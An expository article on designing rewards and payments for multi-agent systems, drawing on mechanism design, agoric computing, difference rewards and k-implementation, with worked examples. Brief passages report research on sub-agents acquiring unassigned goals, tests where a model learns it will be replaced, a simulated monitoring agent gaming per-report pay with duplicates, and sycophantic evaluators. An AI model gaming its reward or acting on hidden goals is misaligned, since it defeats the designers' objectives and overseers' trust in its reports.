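# Setting the objective of a multi-agent system through rewards and payments

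## What it means to give a system of agents an objective

A multi-agent system is a collection of decision-makers, usually computer programs, whose actions affect one another. The builder normally has a goal for the whole system, such as delivering data quickly across a network or answering customers' questions well. But the builder rarely controls each action, because there may be too many agents, or they may know things the builder doesn't, or they may belong to someone else. The builder can still set the rules by which agents earn rewards or payments, and the study of those rules draws on economics, game theory and machine learning.

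In a hypothetical question-answering service, a consumer submits a question, one agent searches for documents, and a second agent writes an answer from those documents. The aim is a good answer at low cost. A quick search costs 1 cent and a thorough one costs 3 cents, while hasty writing costs 1 cent and careful writing costs 2 cents. The answer is worth 10 cents to the consumer if the search is thorough and the writing is careful, and 2 cents otherwise.

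| Search | Writing | Worth to the consumer | Total cost | Worth minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| thorough | careful | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| thorough | hasty | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| quick | careful | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| quick | hasty | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Neither agent has the aim in the last column. The search agent never sees the finished answer, the writing agent doesn't know which documents the search missed, and each bears only its own cost. If the service pays each of them a flat 3 cents per job, the search agent keeps 2 cents if it searches quickly and nothing if it searches thoroughly, while the writing agent keeps 2 cents if it writes hastily and 1 cent if it writes carefully. Both therefore choose the quicker option, and the consumer pays 6 cents for an answer worth 2 cents.

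### Objective, reward and payment

The last column of the table is an example of a *system objective*, written G, which measures how well the whole system does. The *designer*, whoever sets the rules by which agents earn rewards or payments, wants G to be high. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, call G the "world utility", a function that rates the possible histories of the full system, and note that it comes from outside the system. A national economy, for example, has no such function built in, but an observer can choose one, such as gross domestic product averaged over time, and ask how well people serve it while pursuing their own ends. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write it as G(ζ), where ζ is the state of every agent at every moment. An agent that sees only its own part of ζ usually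 could not compute G even if it had the formula.

A *reward* is the number that training pushes a learning agent to increase. In reinforcement learning, the usual method, the agent shifts its behaviour towards actions that brought higher rewards. A *payment* is a transfer from one party to another that the receiver can keep or spend. The designer chooses rewards and payments separately, though payments may be used as rewards. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the difference with two simulated refineries that bid for permits in a cap-and-trade scheme. The auction's payment rule stayed the same across runs, and only the reward changed. When the reward was the refineries' joint profit, the agents learned to collude. When each agent's reward rose with its own profit and fell with its rival's, competition kept the average permit price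 well above zero, and the price ended up oscillating around 550 dollars.

Payments must also balance, since whatever one party receives another has paid, but rewards need not. If G is total worth minus total cost, as in the table, the payments cancel out and can affect G only by changing what the agents do. Wolpert and Tumer describe money between agents as a coupling in which one account rises when another falls, and observe that the same coupling can raise one choice of G while lowering another. For example, if money raises G, it lowers minus G. Whether a market suits a system therefore depends on the objective.

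Systems that use payments have two recurring roles. A *consumer* is a party that values final results and pays for them. A *producer* is an agent that earns payments by making results or parts of results. Wellman's *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* defines both roles formally. A consumer buys the bundle of goods it likes best among those it can afford, and a producer turns some goods into others to maximise revenue minus cost. In the question-answering service, both agents are producers, although the search agent's work reaches the consumer only through the writing agent.

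### The game the agents play

Game theorists describe such a system as a *Markov game*, also called a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Play goes in steps. At each step the system is in some state, for example a question together with the documents found so far. Every agent chooses an action, and the choices together form the joint action. Each agent then receives a reward of its own, and chance picks the next state with probabilities that depend on the current state and the joint action. In notation close to that of *The Oversight Game* (2025), the game is

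$$(S,\; A_1,\dots,A_n,\; P,\; R_1,\dots,R_n),$$

where $S$ is the set of states, $A_i$ the actions open to agent $i$, $P(s' \mid s, a)$ the probability that joint action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R_i(s,a)$ the reward of agent $i$. G appears nowhere in the list. A Markov game is complete without any statement of what the whole is for, and the agents respond to $R_1,\dots,R_n$ alone.

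An agent's *policy* $\pi_i$ is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Write $V_i(\pi)$ for the total reward that agent $i$ can expect when everyone follows the policies $\pi$, with later rewards usually counting for less. An *equilibrium* is a state in which no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour:

$$V_i(\pi) \;\ge\; V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every other policy } \pi_i',$$

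where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of all the other agents, left as they are. Shapley proved that an equilibrium exists in games between two players with exactly opposed interests. Fink later extended the result to many players with any mixture of interests, as *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* recounts.

An equilibrium is not guaranteed to be a good one. Suppose each agent in the service gets half of what the answer is worth instead of the flat fee, and assume for now that someone can observe that worth. If the search agent is thorough and the writing agent is careful, the search agent keeps 5 − 3 = 2 cents and the writing agent keeps 5 − 2 = 3. Either would drop to zero by cutting corners alone, so this is an equilibrium, with G at 5. If both cut corners, each keeps 1 − 1 = 0 cents. A search agent that became thorough on its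 own would then lose 2 cents, and a writing agent that became careful on its own would lose 1, so this is also an equilibrium, with G at 0.

The designer's problem accordingly has two layers. Let θ collect everything that the designer can choose, and let π\*(θ) be the behaviour that the agents settle into under those choices. The designer looks for

$$\max_\theta \; G(\theta, \pi^*(\theta)).$$

In *The Market Is the Reward*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) state the problem in this form for markets of learning agents, using J instead of G. They add the constraint that no person may end up below a reference level, such as that person's outcome in the existing market. They also let π\*(θ) be either an equilibrium or the point at which learning settles. Allowing both is sensible because learners do not always find an equilibrium and, as the half-share rule shows, may find the wrong one.

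### Two design situations

What θ can contain depends on whose agents they are. In some systems the designer trains the agents and can write each $R_i$ directly. Wolpert and Tumer say that the designer then controls the agents' "entire 'psychology'", unlike anti-trust regulators, who have to add penalties to what people already want. Agents with no prior interests have no reason to lie to protect them, so the designer does not need auctions or the similar mechanisms economists use to get honest reports. Some engineers call choosing the agents' rewards *utility design*. *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (2025), for example, chooses the agents' local objectives to improve the price of anarchy, a ratio that compares the worst equilibrium with the best outcome the system could reach.

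In other systems the agents belong to other people and have their own interests, and the designer can only offer them payments. *K-Implementation* (2011) studies a case in which an outsider wants to influence the agents but cannot change the rules of their interaction. Two agents each choose between actions f and s, and the outsider wants the first to choose f and the second to choose s. It promises the first agent 10 units if both choose f, and the second agent 10 units if both choose s. These promises make f the first agent's best choice whatever the second does, and s the second agent's best choice whatever the first does. The agents therefore choose f and s, which triggers neither promise, so the outsider gets the outcome it wanted and pays nothing. This works only if the agents believe that the outsider would pay.

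More often the difficulty is that the agents know something the designer does not. Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, gives the example of an energy authority that must choose one fuel for two people, Alice and Bob. In one state, oil is the fuel that both of them rank first or second, and in the other state it is gas. Only Alice and Bob know the state. Asking them doesn't help, because Alice prefers gas to oil in both states and Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so each gives the same report in both states. The authority instead draws up a two-by-two table with oil and coal in the top row and nuclear power and gas in the bottom row. Alice picks the row while Bob picks the column. In the first state, Bob does better with the left column whatever Alice does, since he ranks oil above coal and nuclear power above gas. Alice ranks oil above nuclear power, so she picks the top row and the result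 is oil. In the second state, similar reasoning, starting from Alice, leads to gas, so the authority gets the right fuel in both states even though Alice and Bob care only about their own preferences.

Systems built on language models fall between these two cases. A company that builds a service from another firm's models can write their instructions and pay for their use, but it may be unable to retrain them. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, go further and argue that designers should apply the economics of delegation wherever a supervising agent hands out subtasks. They reason that a sub-agent holds information its supervisor cannot see, such as the contents of its context window (the text it is currently working from), and that it may also have acquired goals nobody gave it. The first premise is hard to dispute,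 since the search agent in the example has read documents that the writing agent has not. But Rauba and colleagues concede that this hidden information does no harm by itself, so long as the agents' goals agree with the supervisor's. Their argument therefore depends on the second premise, and much of the evidence they cite for it comes from simulated settings, including tests in which a model learns that it is about to be replaced. It is not yet known how common such goals are in working services.

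### Two gaps

A designer can go wrong in choosing G, and can go wrong again in getting the agents to serve it.

The first gap is between what people want and G. Nobody can directly observe what an answer is worth, so suppose the service's designer defines G as the rating consumers give after reading the answer, minus the cost. A fluent, confident answer may earn a high rating even if it is false. Both agents can then serve G perfectly while consumers are misinformed. Changing how the service divides its fees won't help, because the fault is in G. Chen and colleagues warn that agents can game a badly specified market objective just as they can game any other reward.

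The second gap lies between G and what the agents do under their rewards. Chen and colleagues simulated a market in contracts on the release of datasets, in which a monitoring agent gathered the evidence used to decide how each contract should pay out. Paying the monitor per report led it to flood the record with repeats of old reports, although more reports were not the purpose of the market. The number of contracts settled wrongly rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulated world, and increased in 34 of 40 worlds. The simulation is stylised and does not test a deployed market, but the mechanism is simple enough to expect elsewhere.

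*Misspecification* is the general word for a gap of either kind. Rauba and colleagues use the economists' term *agency loss* for the distance between the outcome the delegating party intended and the actual outcome, which can include both gaps. The gaps have different remedies, and a designer can tell them apart by checking the value of G. If G is high and people are still badly served, the designer needs a different G. If G is low although the agents could have reached a better outcome, the designer needs to change the rewards or payments. The order of repair also matters, because attaching better incentives to the rating-based G above would produce more confident false answers.

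### Where the question comes from

Economists were the first to study this question. Eric Maskin traces it through the planning controversy of the 1930s, in which Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that central planning could match or surpass free markets, while Friedrich von Hayek and Ludwig von Mises denied it. Neither side defined its terms well enough to settle the dispute. Leonid Hurwicz supplied definitions in papers of 1960 and 1972, along with the notion of incentive compatibility, the property that agents do best by reporting truthfully. The field that followed, *mechanism design*, reverses the usual direction of economics by starting from a desired outcome to find an institution that would bring it about. The Nobel Prize's *Press release* credits Hurwicz with initiating the theory and Maskin and Roger Myerson with developing it. The three shared the 2007 economics prize for this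 work.

Mechanism design also clarified when a market is enough. According to Maskin, economists broadly agree that the market is the best mechanism when there are many buyers and sellers and no significant *externalities*, which are costs or benefits that fall on anyone outside the transaction. When either condition fails, designers can generally improve on the market. For example, a service with one search agent and one writing agent has too few buyers and sellers to meet the first condition.

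Computer scientists began using markets to organise programs in the 1980s and 1990s. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) traces one line of this work from John Holland's "bucket brigade", in which simple rules inside a program bid for the right to post messages, to Eric Baum's Hayek machine, in which agents buy and sell the right to act and collect reward. Wellman developed another approach, market-oriented programming, which allocated resources among planning programs by computing the equilibrium of an artificial economy of consumers and producers. He kept each agent's preferences and methods private, partly so that the system could include agents the designers did not directly control.

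Around 2000, David Wolpert, Kagan Tumer and their colleagues at NASA proposed letting each agent in a system learn from its own reward. Engineers had usually built large distributed systems by modelling the whole and then tuning the interactions by hand, which was slow and often gave fragile results. With learning agents, the designer's task was to find reward functions that would make G high if the agents succeeded in pursuing them. Wolpert and Tumer called this an inverse problem because the designer starts with the desired global behaviour and looks for local rules that produce it, while most sciences that study collectives start with the rules and work out the global behaviour. One of their solutions was the difference reward, which gives each agent G minus what G would be without that agent.

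## Choosing who supplies the reward

The half-share rule in the question-answering service requires someone who can observe what an answer is worth. Whoever supplies that number largely decides what the agents will work towards. The designer can write a formula in advance, consumers can bid for the results they want, or an evaluator, human or model, can score results on consumers' behalf. An outside party that controls none of the rules can also add payments to those already on offer.

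| Supplier of the reward | What the supplier must know | The objective that results |
|---|---|---|
| Designer, by formula | how to compute the value of any result from things the system can measure | the formula |
| Consumers, by bidding | what each result is worth to themselves | what consumers want, weighted by what they can spend |
| Evaluator, by scoring | how to tell a good result from a bad one | the evaluator's judgement |
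| Outside party, by added payments | what the agents did, and what they could gain by acting otherwise | the agents' existing aims, shifted towards the outsider's target |

### A formula from the designer

A formula works best when one owner has one measurable goal, as in the cargo problem that Wellman used to test his artificial economies. One shipment of 10 units must cross a small network from location 1 to location 4, and another of 10 units must go the opposite way, using the fewest transport resources in total. Each link uses more resources per unit as its traffic grows. A planner who knows these rates for every link can compute the total for any plan, and the best plan uses 1,136 units of resources. The designer can check a formula before any agent learns from it, and can include the interests of people who will never be customers.

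The argument against a formula is that the designer may not know enough to write a good one. Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, argue that fixed, general rules for sharing out a computer's resources cannot account for the merits of particular activities at particular times. One of their examples is the round-robin scheduler, which gives every running process an equal turn on the processor. A user can take a larger share by starting more processes, and a job that could wait until tomorrow gets the same turn as an urgent one. In their view, thousands of programmers hold the knowledge of such priorities, and no central planner could gather it. This argument is strong where priorities differ between people and change by the hour, but weak in the cargo problem, where a single measurable total captures everything that matters.

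### Consumers in place of a reward function

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh start from a market like the Hayek machine, in which agents inside one learning system trade the right to act. At each step the highest bidder pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, changes the state of the system, and collects whatever the designer's reward function $R$ assigns to the change. They then propose, in one sentence, that a class of "consumers" who bid on desirable states could replace $R$. They leave the details open, but the simplest version would be

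$$R(s') = \sum_c b_c(s'),$$

where $b_c(s')$ is the amount that consumer $c$ offers for the new state $s'$. The producers need no redesign, because an agent that brings about a wanted state collects money for it as before.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh intend the idea for training on human feedback when people disagree. A designer who writes a single reward function has to settle the disagreement beforehand, whereas consumers can each bid for what they prefer. The two researchers report no experiments, so the idea is untested, and they say precise theoretical results are the most pressing need.

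Bidding on states is also difficult because several people may benefit from the same one. Suppose an answer costs 5 cents to produce, everyone can read it once it exists, and two readers each value it at 4 cents. Together they value it at 8 cents, but if one offers 4, the other needs to offer only 1. Each therefore has a reason to hold back, and the offers may fall short of 5. Drexler and Miller (1988), in *Incentive Engineering*, met the same problem in computer storage, where several programs could each pledge a limited sum to keep a shared object in memory. The pledges together measured total demand, but each program had a reason to stop paying if the others would continue. A second design by Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh divides the state into separate goods that agents can own. This should help with results that one buyer uses alone, but not with results that everyone shares.

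In 1988, Miller and Drexler had already given this role to consumers, the people using a network of programs with many owners. They called such systems *agoric*, after the Greek word for a marketplace. The owners of processors and storage charge programs for using them. Each program passes its costs on to the programs it serves and may add a royalty, so the final user pays for everything. If that user also owns the machines, the money circulates and its only benefit is the information that prices carry. The only rule a program needs is to sell its output for more than its inputs cost. Where prices reflect how much each input is worth to the rest of the system, a program that follows this rule adds more value than it uses up.

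Nobody writes down G in an agoric system. Miller and Drexler say that such a system will typically have no goals as a whole, and they would judge it by how well it achieves the goals that individuals set. In support, they cite laboratory markets in which people who knew nothing of one another's preferences quickly reached the prices that are optimal in economic theory, and similar markets in which simple programs did about as well. These experiments are fair evidence that traders with limited knowledge can find the right prices. But the people were trading abstract tokens, so the experiments don't show whether buyers can judge what a complicated result is worth to them.

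Miller and Drexler themselves give a good argument against using prices everywhere. Advertising, negotiation and accounting all use resources, and for small enough transactions this overhead exceeds any gain from better decisions. The same reasoning explains why firms exist, since a firm gives its staff instructions instead of buying each task from them. Miller and Drexler therefore expect computational markets to contain "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". A designer could follow this pattern in the question-answering service by letting consumers bid for finished answers and dividing the proceeds between the two agents by formula.

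Wellman used consumers differently. In his market-oriented programming, the planning problem may have no customers in it at all, and the designer invents the consumers. Each consumer $i$ can spend what its initial bundle of goods $e_i$, its *endowment*, would fetch, and chooses the bundle $x_i$ that solves

$$\max_{x_i}\; u_i(x_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad p \cdot x_i \le p \cdot e_i,$$

where $u_i$ measures its preferences and $p$ is the list of prices. Wellman's program runs a separate auction for each good. Agents tell each auction how much they would buy or sell at any price, the auction posts the price at which supply meets demand, and agents revise their bids as other prices move. When no agent wants to revise, the economy is in equilibrium.

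In Wellman's first economy for the cargo problem, the two shippers divided the cost of a shared link in proportion to their use of it. Extra cargo raised the cost for both, but the shipper that sent it paid only part of the increase. Each shipper sent 2.86 units over the shared link, for a total cost of 1,143. Wellman then added *carriers*, producers that each ran one link and charged the full cost of an extra unit of traffic. The total fell to 1,136, the planner's optimum. Shippers now spent 1,514, of which the carriers kept 378 as profit, which Wellman returned to the shippers in equal shares. The shippers had the same preferences in both versions, so a designer who lets consumers supply the reward must still ensure that prices cover the costs that one agent imposes on another. Wellman also assumes that no agent tries to influence prices and that unit costs do not fall as output grows.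 A system with few agents or large set-up costs may violate either assumption.

### Budgets as weights

Consumers in all of these designs pay out of limited funds, and those funds determine how much each consumer's wishes count. For example, if a producer has 10 hours of work to sell, and two consumers with budgets of 90 and 10 spend everything on that work, all 10 hours sell at a price of (90 + 10) / 10 = 10 per hour. The first consumer gets 9 hours and the second gets 1.

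Suppose instead that a planner hands out the hours, giving $a$ to the first consumer and $b$ to the second, so as to maximise

$$90 \log a + 10 \log b \quad \text{subject to} \quad a + b = 10.$$

The logarithm makes each further hour worth less than the one before. At the best division the planner can gain nothing by moving a little time from one person to the other, which means that 90/a = 10/b. The solution is again 9 hours and 1 hour, and both fractions equal 10, the market price. For any number of consumers with budgets $B_i$ and a total of $H$ hours, the market gives consumer $i$ the amount

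$$x_i = H \, \frac{B_i}{\sum_j B_j},$$

which maximises $\sum_i B_i \log x_i$. The budgets are the weights in the objective.

With equal budgets, each consumer gets 5 hours. Whether this is better than the nine-to-one split depends on how much weight each consumer gets. The weighted objective above is about 198 for the nine-to-one split and about 161 for the equal split. If both consumers count equally and the objective is log a + log b, the equal split scores higher, at about 3.2 compared with 2.2. A designer who objects to the nine-to-one split is therefore objecting to the weights, not to how the market works.

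The formula for $x_i$ also has no term for need. If the second consumer's need becomes desperate, he still has only 10 to spend and gets one hour. People who normally hold some money back can offer more in an emergency, but never more than they have. Someone with no budget has a weight of zero, and so does anyone who is harmed by the work but buys nothing.

Drexler and Miller's storage and scheduling rules are an example of this in a computer. The rules guarantee that a process will eventually run, and that useful data will stay in memory, only for what Drexler and Miller call a *well-funded* object, which typically represents a human user, and only while that object remains solvent. In their auction for processor time, a waiting bid rises automatically, which helps low bidders eventually win. But if the bid rises above the bidder's account balance, the auction house replaces it with a fixed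 bid equal to that balance, which may never win. Objects that cannot pay rent are evicted from storage. Drexler and Miller argue that these evictions will typically make storage more useful overall, since an object's income reflects how much users value it. This holds only if users' values are weighted by their budgets, and a poor user's most important data may be evicted first.

### Setting the budgets deliberately

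A designer who dislikes the weights can change the budgets and keep the market. Two theorems from economics, which Wellman relies on, offer some support for this under standard assumptions. The first is that every competitive equilibrium is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no agent can do better unless another does worse. The second is that any feasible Pareto optimal outcome is an equilibrium for some initial distribution of endowments. The designer can thus aim at a preferred outcome by distributing endowments and letting agents trade. However, the second theorem guarantees only that a suitable distribution exists. To find it, the designer may need the knowledge of people's circumstances that the market was meant to make unnecessary.

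Mullen and Wellman (1995), in *A Simple Computational Market for Network Information Services*, made one such choice in modelling Blue-Skies, a weather-image service at the University of Michigan. They took past demand as the target and worked backwards through each stage of production to find the resources it required. Producing 400 units of images, for example, took at least 1,800 units of network resources. The whole economy needed 170,800 units, which they split equally between two consumers because the two had identical preferences and the network was symmetric. For less symmetric cases, they suggested endowments in proportion to past demand. This is convenient, but it preserves any past inequality. A site that used the service little because it could not afford more would again receive a small budget.

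*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving users equal amounts of a special currency, which their AI assistants would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power, datasets and priority in a queue. The assistants would bid according to how much their users wanted each resource. The scheme draws on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose standard of fairness is the *envy test*. An allocation passes if, after the auction, nobody prefers another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. In the example above, equal budgets pass the test, while budgets of 90 and 10 fail it. Equal budgets correct for differences in wealth but not for differences in need. If one person needs eight hours to finish a job and gets five, the allocation still passes, because the other consumer's five hours would be no better.

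Tomašev and colleagues raise several objections to their own scheme. A more capable assistant may bid more cleverly with the same budget, which could restore some of the advantage that equal budgets remove. People who have no assistant, or who don't want one to act for them, would need some other way to be heard. One person could also claim many budgets under false identities. If one of two people registers nine accounts and the other registers one, equal budgets per account reproduce the nine-to-one split. The proposed defence is *proof of personhood*, a credential showing that an account belongs to a unique human. Existing systems establish this with iris scans or vouching by people already verified. And if users can exchange the special currency for ordinary money, richer users could buy larger budgets, so the exchange would need regulation.

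The same proposal includes "mission economies", which would direct agents towards collective goals such as slowing climate change. In the example, a public body might add a mission budget of 100 and spend it on the same producer's time. The price would double, the mission would get 5 hours, and the two consumers' shares would halve to 4.5 hours and half an hour. If the public body instead raised 40 through a levy on the larger budget, the mission would get 4 hours and the consumers 5 hours and 1 hour, so only the consumer who paid the levy would lose time.

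A mission also leaves the designer's original problem in place, since someone must still define and measure progress. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that earlier mission-oriented policies have not yet produced results in many areas. Critics of those policies object, among other things, that governments pick winners and that success on one goal can damage another, as when environmental measures slow growth in poorer countries. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes both equal budgets and missions but tests neither.

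### A score from an evaluator

An evaluator needs less foresight than a designer, because recognising a good answer is often easier than specifying in advance what makes one good. An evaluator can also help where consumers cannot judge quality themselves, and can count everyone equally, whatever their budgets. Evaluation is easy to combine with a market. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh sketch a market in which language models take turns adding steps to a chain of reasoning. Human feedback sets the reward for the finished answer, and bids between the models set the rewards for earlier steps.

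Expert evaluation costs money, but an evaluator does not have to check everything. Miller and Drexler describe a reputation service that buys from producers while posing as an ordinary customer, as a restaurant critic does, and sells its findings to real customers. Since any customer might be the evaluator, producers have a reason to serve all of them well. Miller and Drexler also suggest that a producer without a track record could post a cash bond and forfeit it for poor work. In the question-answering service, hasty writing saves 1 cent. If an evaluator checks one answer in ten, careful writing is more profitable only if the writing agent loses more than 10 cents for a failed check.

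The main objection is that the evaluator's judgement becomes the objective, including its errors, as happened when consumer ratings favoured fluent but false answers. Tomašev and colleagues list flaws in current AI systems that would matter if such a system did the scoring, including false statements, vulnerability to deliberate manipulation, and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Human evaluators can be fooled too, and an evaluator paid by producers has a reason to be generous. Miller and Drexler propose testing the reputation services in the same undercover way, which should catch careless evaluators but not errors that all evaluators share.

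### Payments from an outside party

The last supplier, an outsider, has the least power. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz allow the outsider only to promise payments, not to forbid actions or fine anyone. They assume only that no agent uses a *dominated* action, meaning one for which some other action never does worse and sometimes does better. The k in the title is the most that the outsider will actually have to pay.

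The half-share rule left the question-answering service with a second, bad equilibrium in which both agents cut corners. An outsider can remove this equilibrium by making two promises that it won't have to pay. It promises the search agent 3 cents if the search is thorough but the writing is hasty, and the writing agent 2 cents if the writing is careful but the search is quick. The table shows how many cents each agent keeps, including any promised payments.

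| Agent and choice | If the other agent does good work | If the other agent cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Search agent, thorough | 2 | −2 + 3 = 1 |
| Search agent, quick | 0 | 0 |
| Writing agent, careful | 3 | −1 + 2 = 1 |
| Writing agent, hasty | 0 | 0 |

The promises make good work each agent's better choice whatever the other does, so the event that would trigger payment doesn't occur and the outsider owes nothing on either promise.

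Some targets do cost money. For a target $z$, which names one action $z_i$ for each agent, Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the lowest possible cost is

$$k(z) = \sum_i \max_{x_i} \bigl[ U_i(x_i, z_{-i}) - U_i(z_i, z_{-i}) \bigr],$$

where $U_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff before any promises and $z_{-i}$ stands for the target actions of the others. Each term is the most that one agent could gain by abandoning the target while everyone else kept to it. Every term is zero exactly when the target is already an equilibrium, so those are the targets an outsider can secure for free. Under the flat fee of 3 cents per job, by contrast, the search agent gains 2 cents by searching quickly and the writing agent gains 1 cent by writing hastily. Securing good work then costs the outsider 3 cents on every job. For a consumer, who gains 8 cents when an answer worth 2 becomes one worth 10, the payment would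 still be worthwhile.

The method requires the outsider to see what each agent did, and seeing the result may not be enough. A thorough search with hasty writing and a quick search with careful writing both produce an answer worth 2 cents, so the outsider cannot tell from the answer's quality which promised payment is due. *K-Implementation* mentions one setting where the outsider can see even more than the actions: an administrator runs programs submitted by users and can read them but not alter them.

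The agents must also act separately, because agents who can share money could agree to collect a promised payment. In the earlier example with promises of 10 units, f and s stood for a fast and a slow service provider. The outsider wants the first agent to take the fast provider and the second to take the slow one, which earns them 6 and 4, or 10 in total. If both take the fast one, they earn only 3 each, but the promise to the first agent raises their total to 16, so they could both gain by sharing the fast provider and splitting the money. Promises of 2 to the first agent and 5 to the second would make the same choices dominant and leave nothing to gain from such a deal, so the outsider should promise no more than the task requires.

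An outsider would often accept any of several outcomes, but deciding whether it can secure one of them within a given budget is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that when the agents have private information, the outsider can no longer always secure an equilibrium for free, although it can in a class of auctions.

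## Dividing a shared objective into a reward for each agent

A designer who trains the agents and can compute G must still choose a reward for each one, and a poor choice can lead even capable learners to a bad result.

Suppose three agents each send their work to server A or server B. Server A produces 6 units in total with one user, 8 with two and 6 with three, because a third user slows the others down. Server B produces 1 unit per user. G is the total output of both servers.

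| Agents on A | Output of A | Output of B | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

### Four candidate rewards

The most obvious reward for an agent is the output it receives. If the users of A split its output equally, each gets 6 units when alone, 4 as one of two, and 2 as one of three. All of these are more than the 1 unit from B, so all three agents choose A and G is 6. The third agent gains 1 unit by moving from B to A, but its reward doesn't include the 2 units that each of the others loses as a result.

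The designer can instead give every agent G itself, the *team reward*. Three agents on A then get 6 each, and any one of them would get 9 by moving to B. Once two are on A, no agent gains by moving.

The *difference reward* gives agent $i$ only what its presence adds:

$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i}),$$

where $z$ is the joint action and $z_{-i}$ is the same joint action without agent $i$. The first user of A adds 6 units, the second adds 2, and the third takes away 2, while any user of B adds 1. An agent that finds two others on A therefore does better on B (1 instead of −2), and an agent that finds one other on A does better by joining it (2 instead of 1). The equilibrium has two agents on A, with G at 9. Wolpert and Tumer named this reward the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film, and the same subtraction underlies the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments that economists use with self-interested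 agents.

At this equilibrium the three difference rewards are 2, 2 and 1, which add up to 5 although G is 9. That is harmless for rewards, which do not have to balance. A designer who wants shares that add up to G can use the *Shapley share*. The designer imagines the agents arriving one at a time, notes how much G rises when agent $i$ arrives, and averages over all possible orders of arrival:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[G(S \cup \{i\}) - G(S)\bigr],$$

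where $n$ is the number of agents and $G(S)$ is what G would be if only the agents in group $S$ were present. With all three on A, an agent is equally likely to arrive first, second or third, so its share is (6 + 2 − 2)/3 = 2. With two on A, each gets (6 + 2)/2 = 4. These are the same numbers as the equal split, so all three agents again choose A and G is again 6. Dividing the total fairly does not make the total large. The sums also get long quickly, since $n$ agents form $2^n$ groups: 8 for three agents, and over a million for twenty.

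### Factoredness and learnability

Wolpert and Tumer, in *Reinforcement Learning in Distributed Domains*, give two tests for any proposed reward $g_i$. The reward is *factored* if, for any two joint actions $z$ and $z'$ that differ only in what agent $i$ does,

$$g_i(z) \ge g_i(z') \quad \text{exactly when} \quad G(z) \ge G(z').$$

The equal split fails this test because the third agent's move from B to A raises its share from 1 to 2 and lowers G from 9 to 6. The team reward passes because it is G itself. The difference reward passes because the subtracted term does not depend on what agent $i$ does, so the agent's own move changes $D_i$ and G by the same amount. The same holds for any reward that equals G minus something the agent cannot affect.

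A weaker test, that G must rise whenever every agent's reward rises, is not enough. The equal split passes it because the shares add up to G, yet the agents still end up at 6. Wolpert and Tumer warn that some systems of this kind quickly settle at a minimum of G.

At an equilibrium of a factored system, no single agent can raise G by changing its behavior, but two agents changing their behavior together might. In the question-answering service, either agent would lower G by improving alone, so the bad equilibrium under the half-share rule is also an equilibrium under team and difference rewards.

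A related notion in game theory is the *potential game*. A game has a potential $P$ if, whenever one agent changes its action, that agent's reward changes by exactly as much as $P$. If agents take turns making moves that raise their own rewards, $P$ rises at every step, so with finitely many joint actions the process must stop at an equilibrium. Under team or difference rewards, G is the potential. The equal split has a different potential, which for the servers is 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 with two agents on A and 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 with three. The agents therefore settle with three on A, even though G is lower there.

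The other test, *learnability*, measures how far a reward responds to the agent's own action compared with everyone else's. Wolpert and Tumer define it, for small changes, as a ratio of gradients:

$$\lambda_i(z) = \frac{\lVert \nabla_{z_i}\, g_i(z) \rVert}{\lVert \nabla_{z_{-i}}\, g_i(z) \rVert}.$$

The team reward does badly here as systems grow. Suppose a company runs 100 separate copies of the server example and defines G as their combined output. While the agents are still choosing at random, the output of the other 99 copies has a standard deviation of about 19 units, but one agent's choice changes G by at most 5. An agent paid in G would need a great many rounds to learn which server is better. The difference reward subtracts the output of the other 99 copies exactly, so it depends only on the agent's own group. In *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents*,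 Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert compare the team reward to stock options, which motivate staff better in a small company than in a large one, where no employee can see the effect of their work on the share price. They also note that a reward generally can't be both factored and completely free of other agents' influence.

| Reward | Result for the three agents | Factored? | In 100 copies, depends on |
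|---|---|---|---|
| Own takings | three on A, G = 6 | not in general | the agent's own group |
| Team reward | two on A, G = 9 | always | all 300 agents |
| Difference reward | two on A, G = 9 | yes, if the agent can't affect the subtracted term | the agent's own group |
| Shapley share | three on A, G = 6 | not in general | the agent's own group |

### The bar and the leaders

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer tested these ideas on a version of the economist Brian Arthur's bar problem. Each week 168 agents each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with $x$ visitors is worth

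$$\alpha\, x\, e^{-x/6},$$

where $\alpha$ is a weight for that night. The value peaks at 6 visitors and falls away as the bar fills up, and there are four times as many agents as it would take to put 6 in the bar every night. G is the sum over nights and weeks. Each agent kept a running estimate of the reward for each night and usually picked a night with a high estimate. The learning algorithm and its settings stayed the same throughout, and only the reward changed: an equal share of the night's value, the team reward, or the difference reward. Wolpert and colleagues averaged the results over 50 runs.

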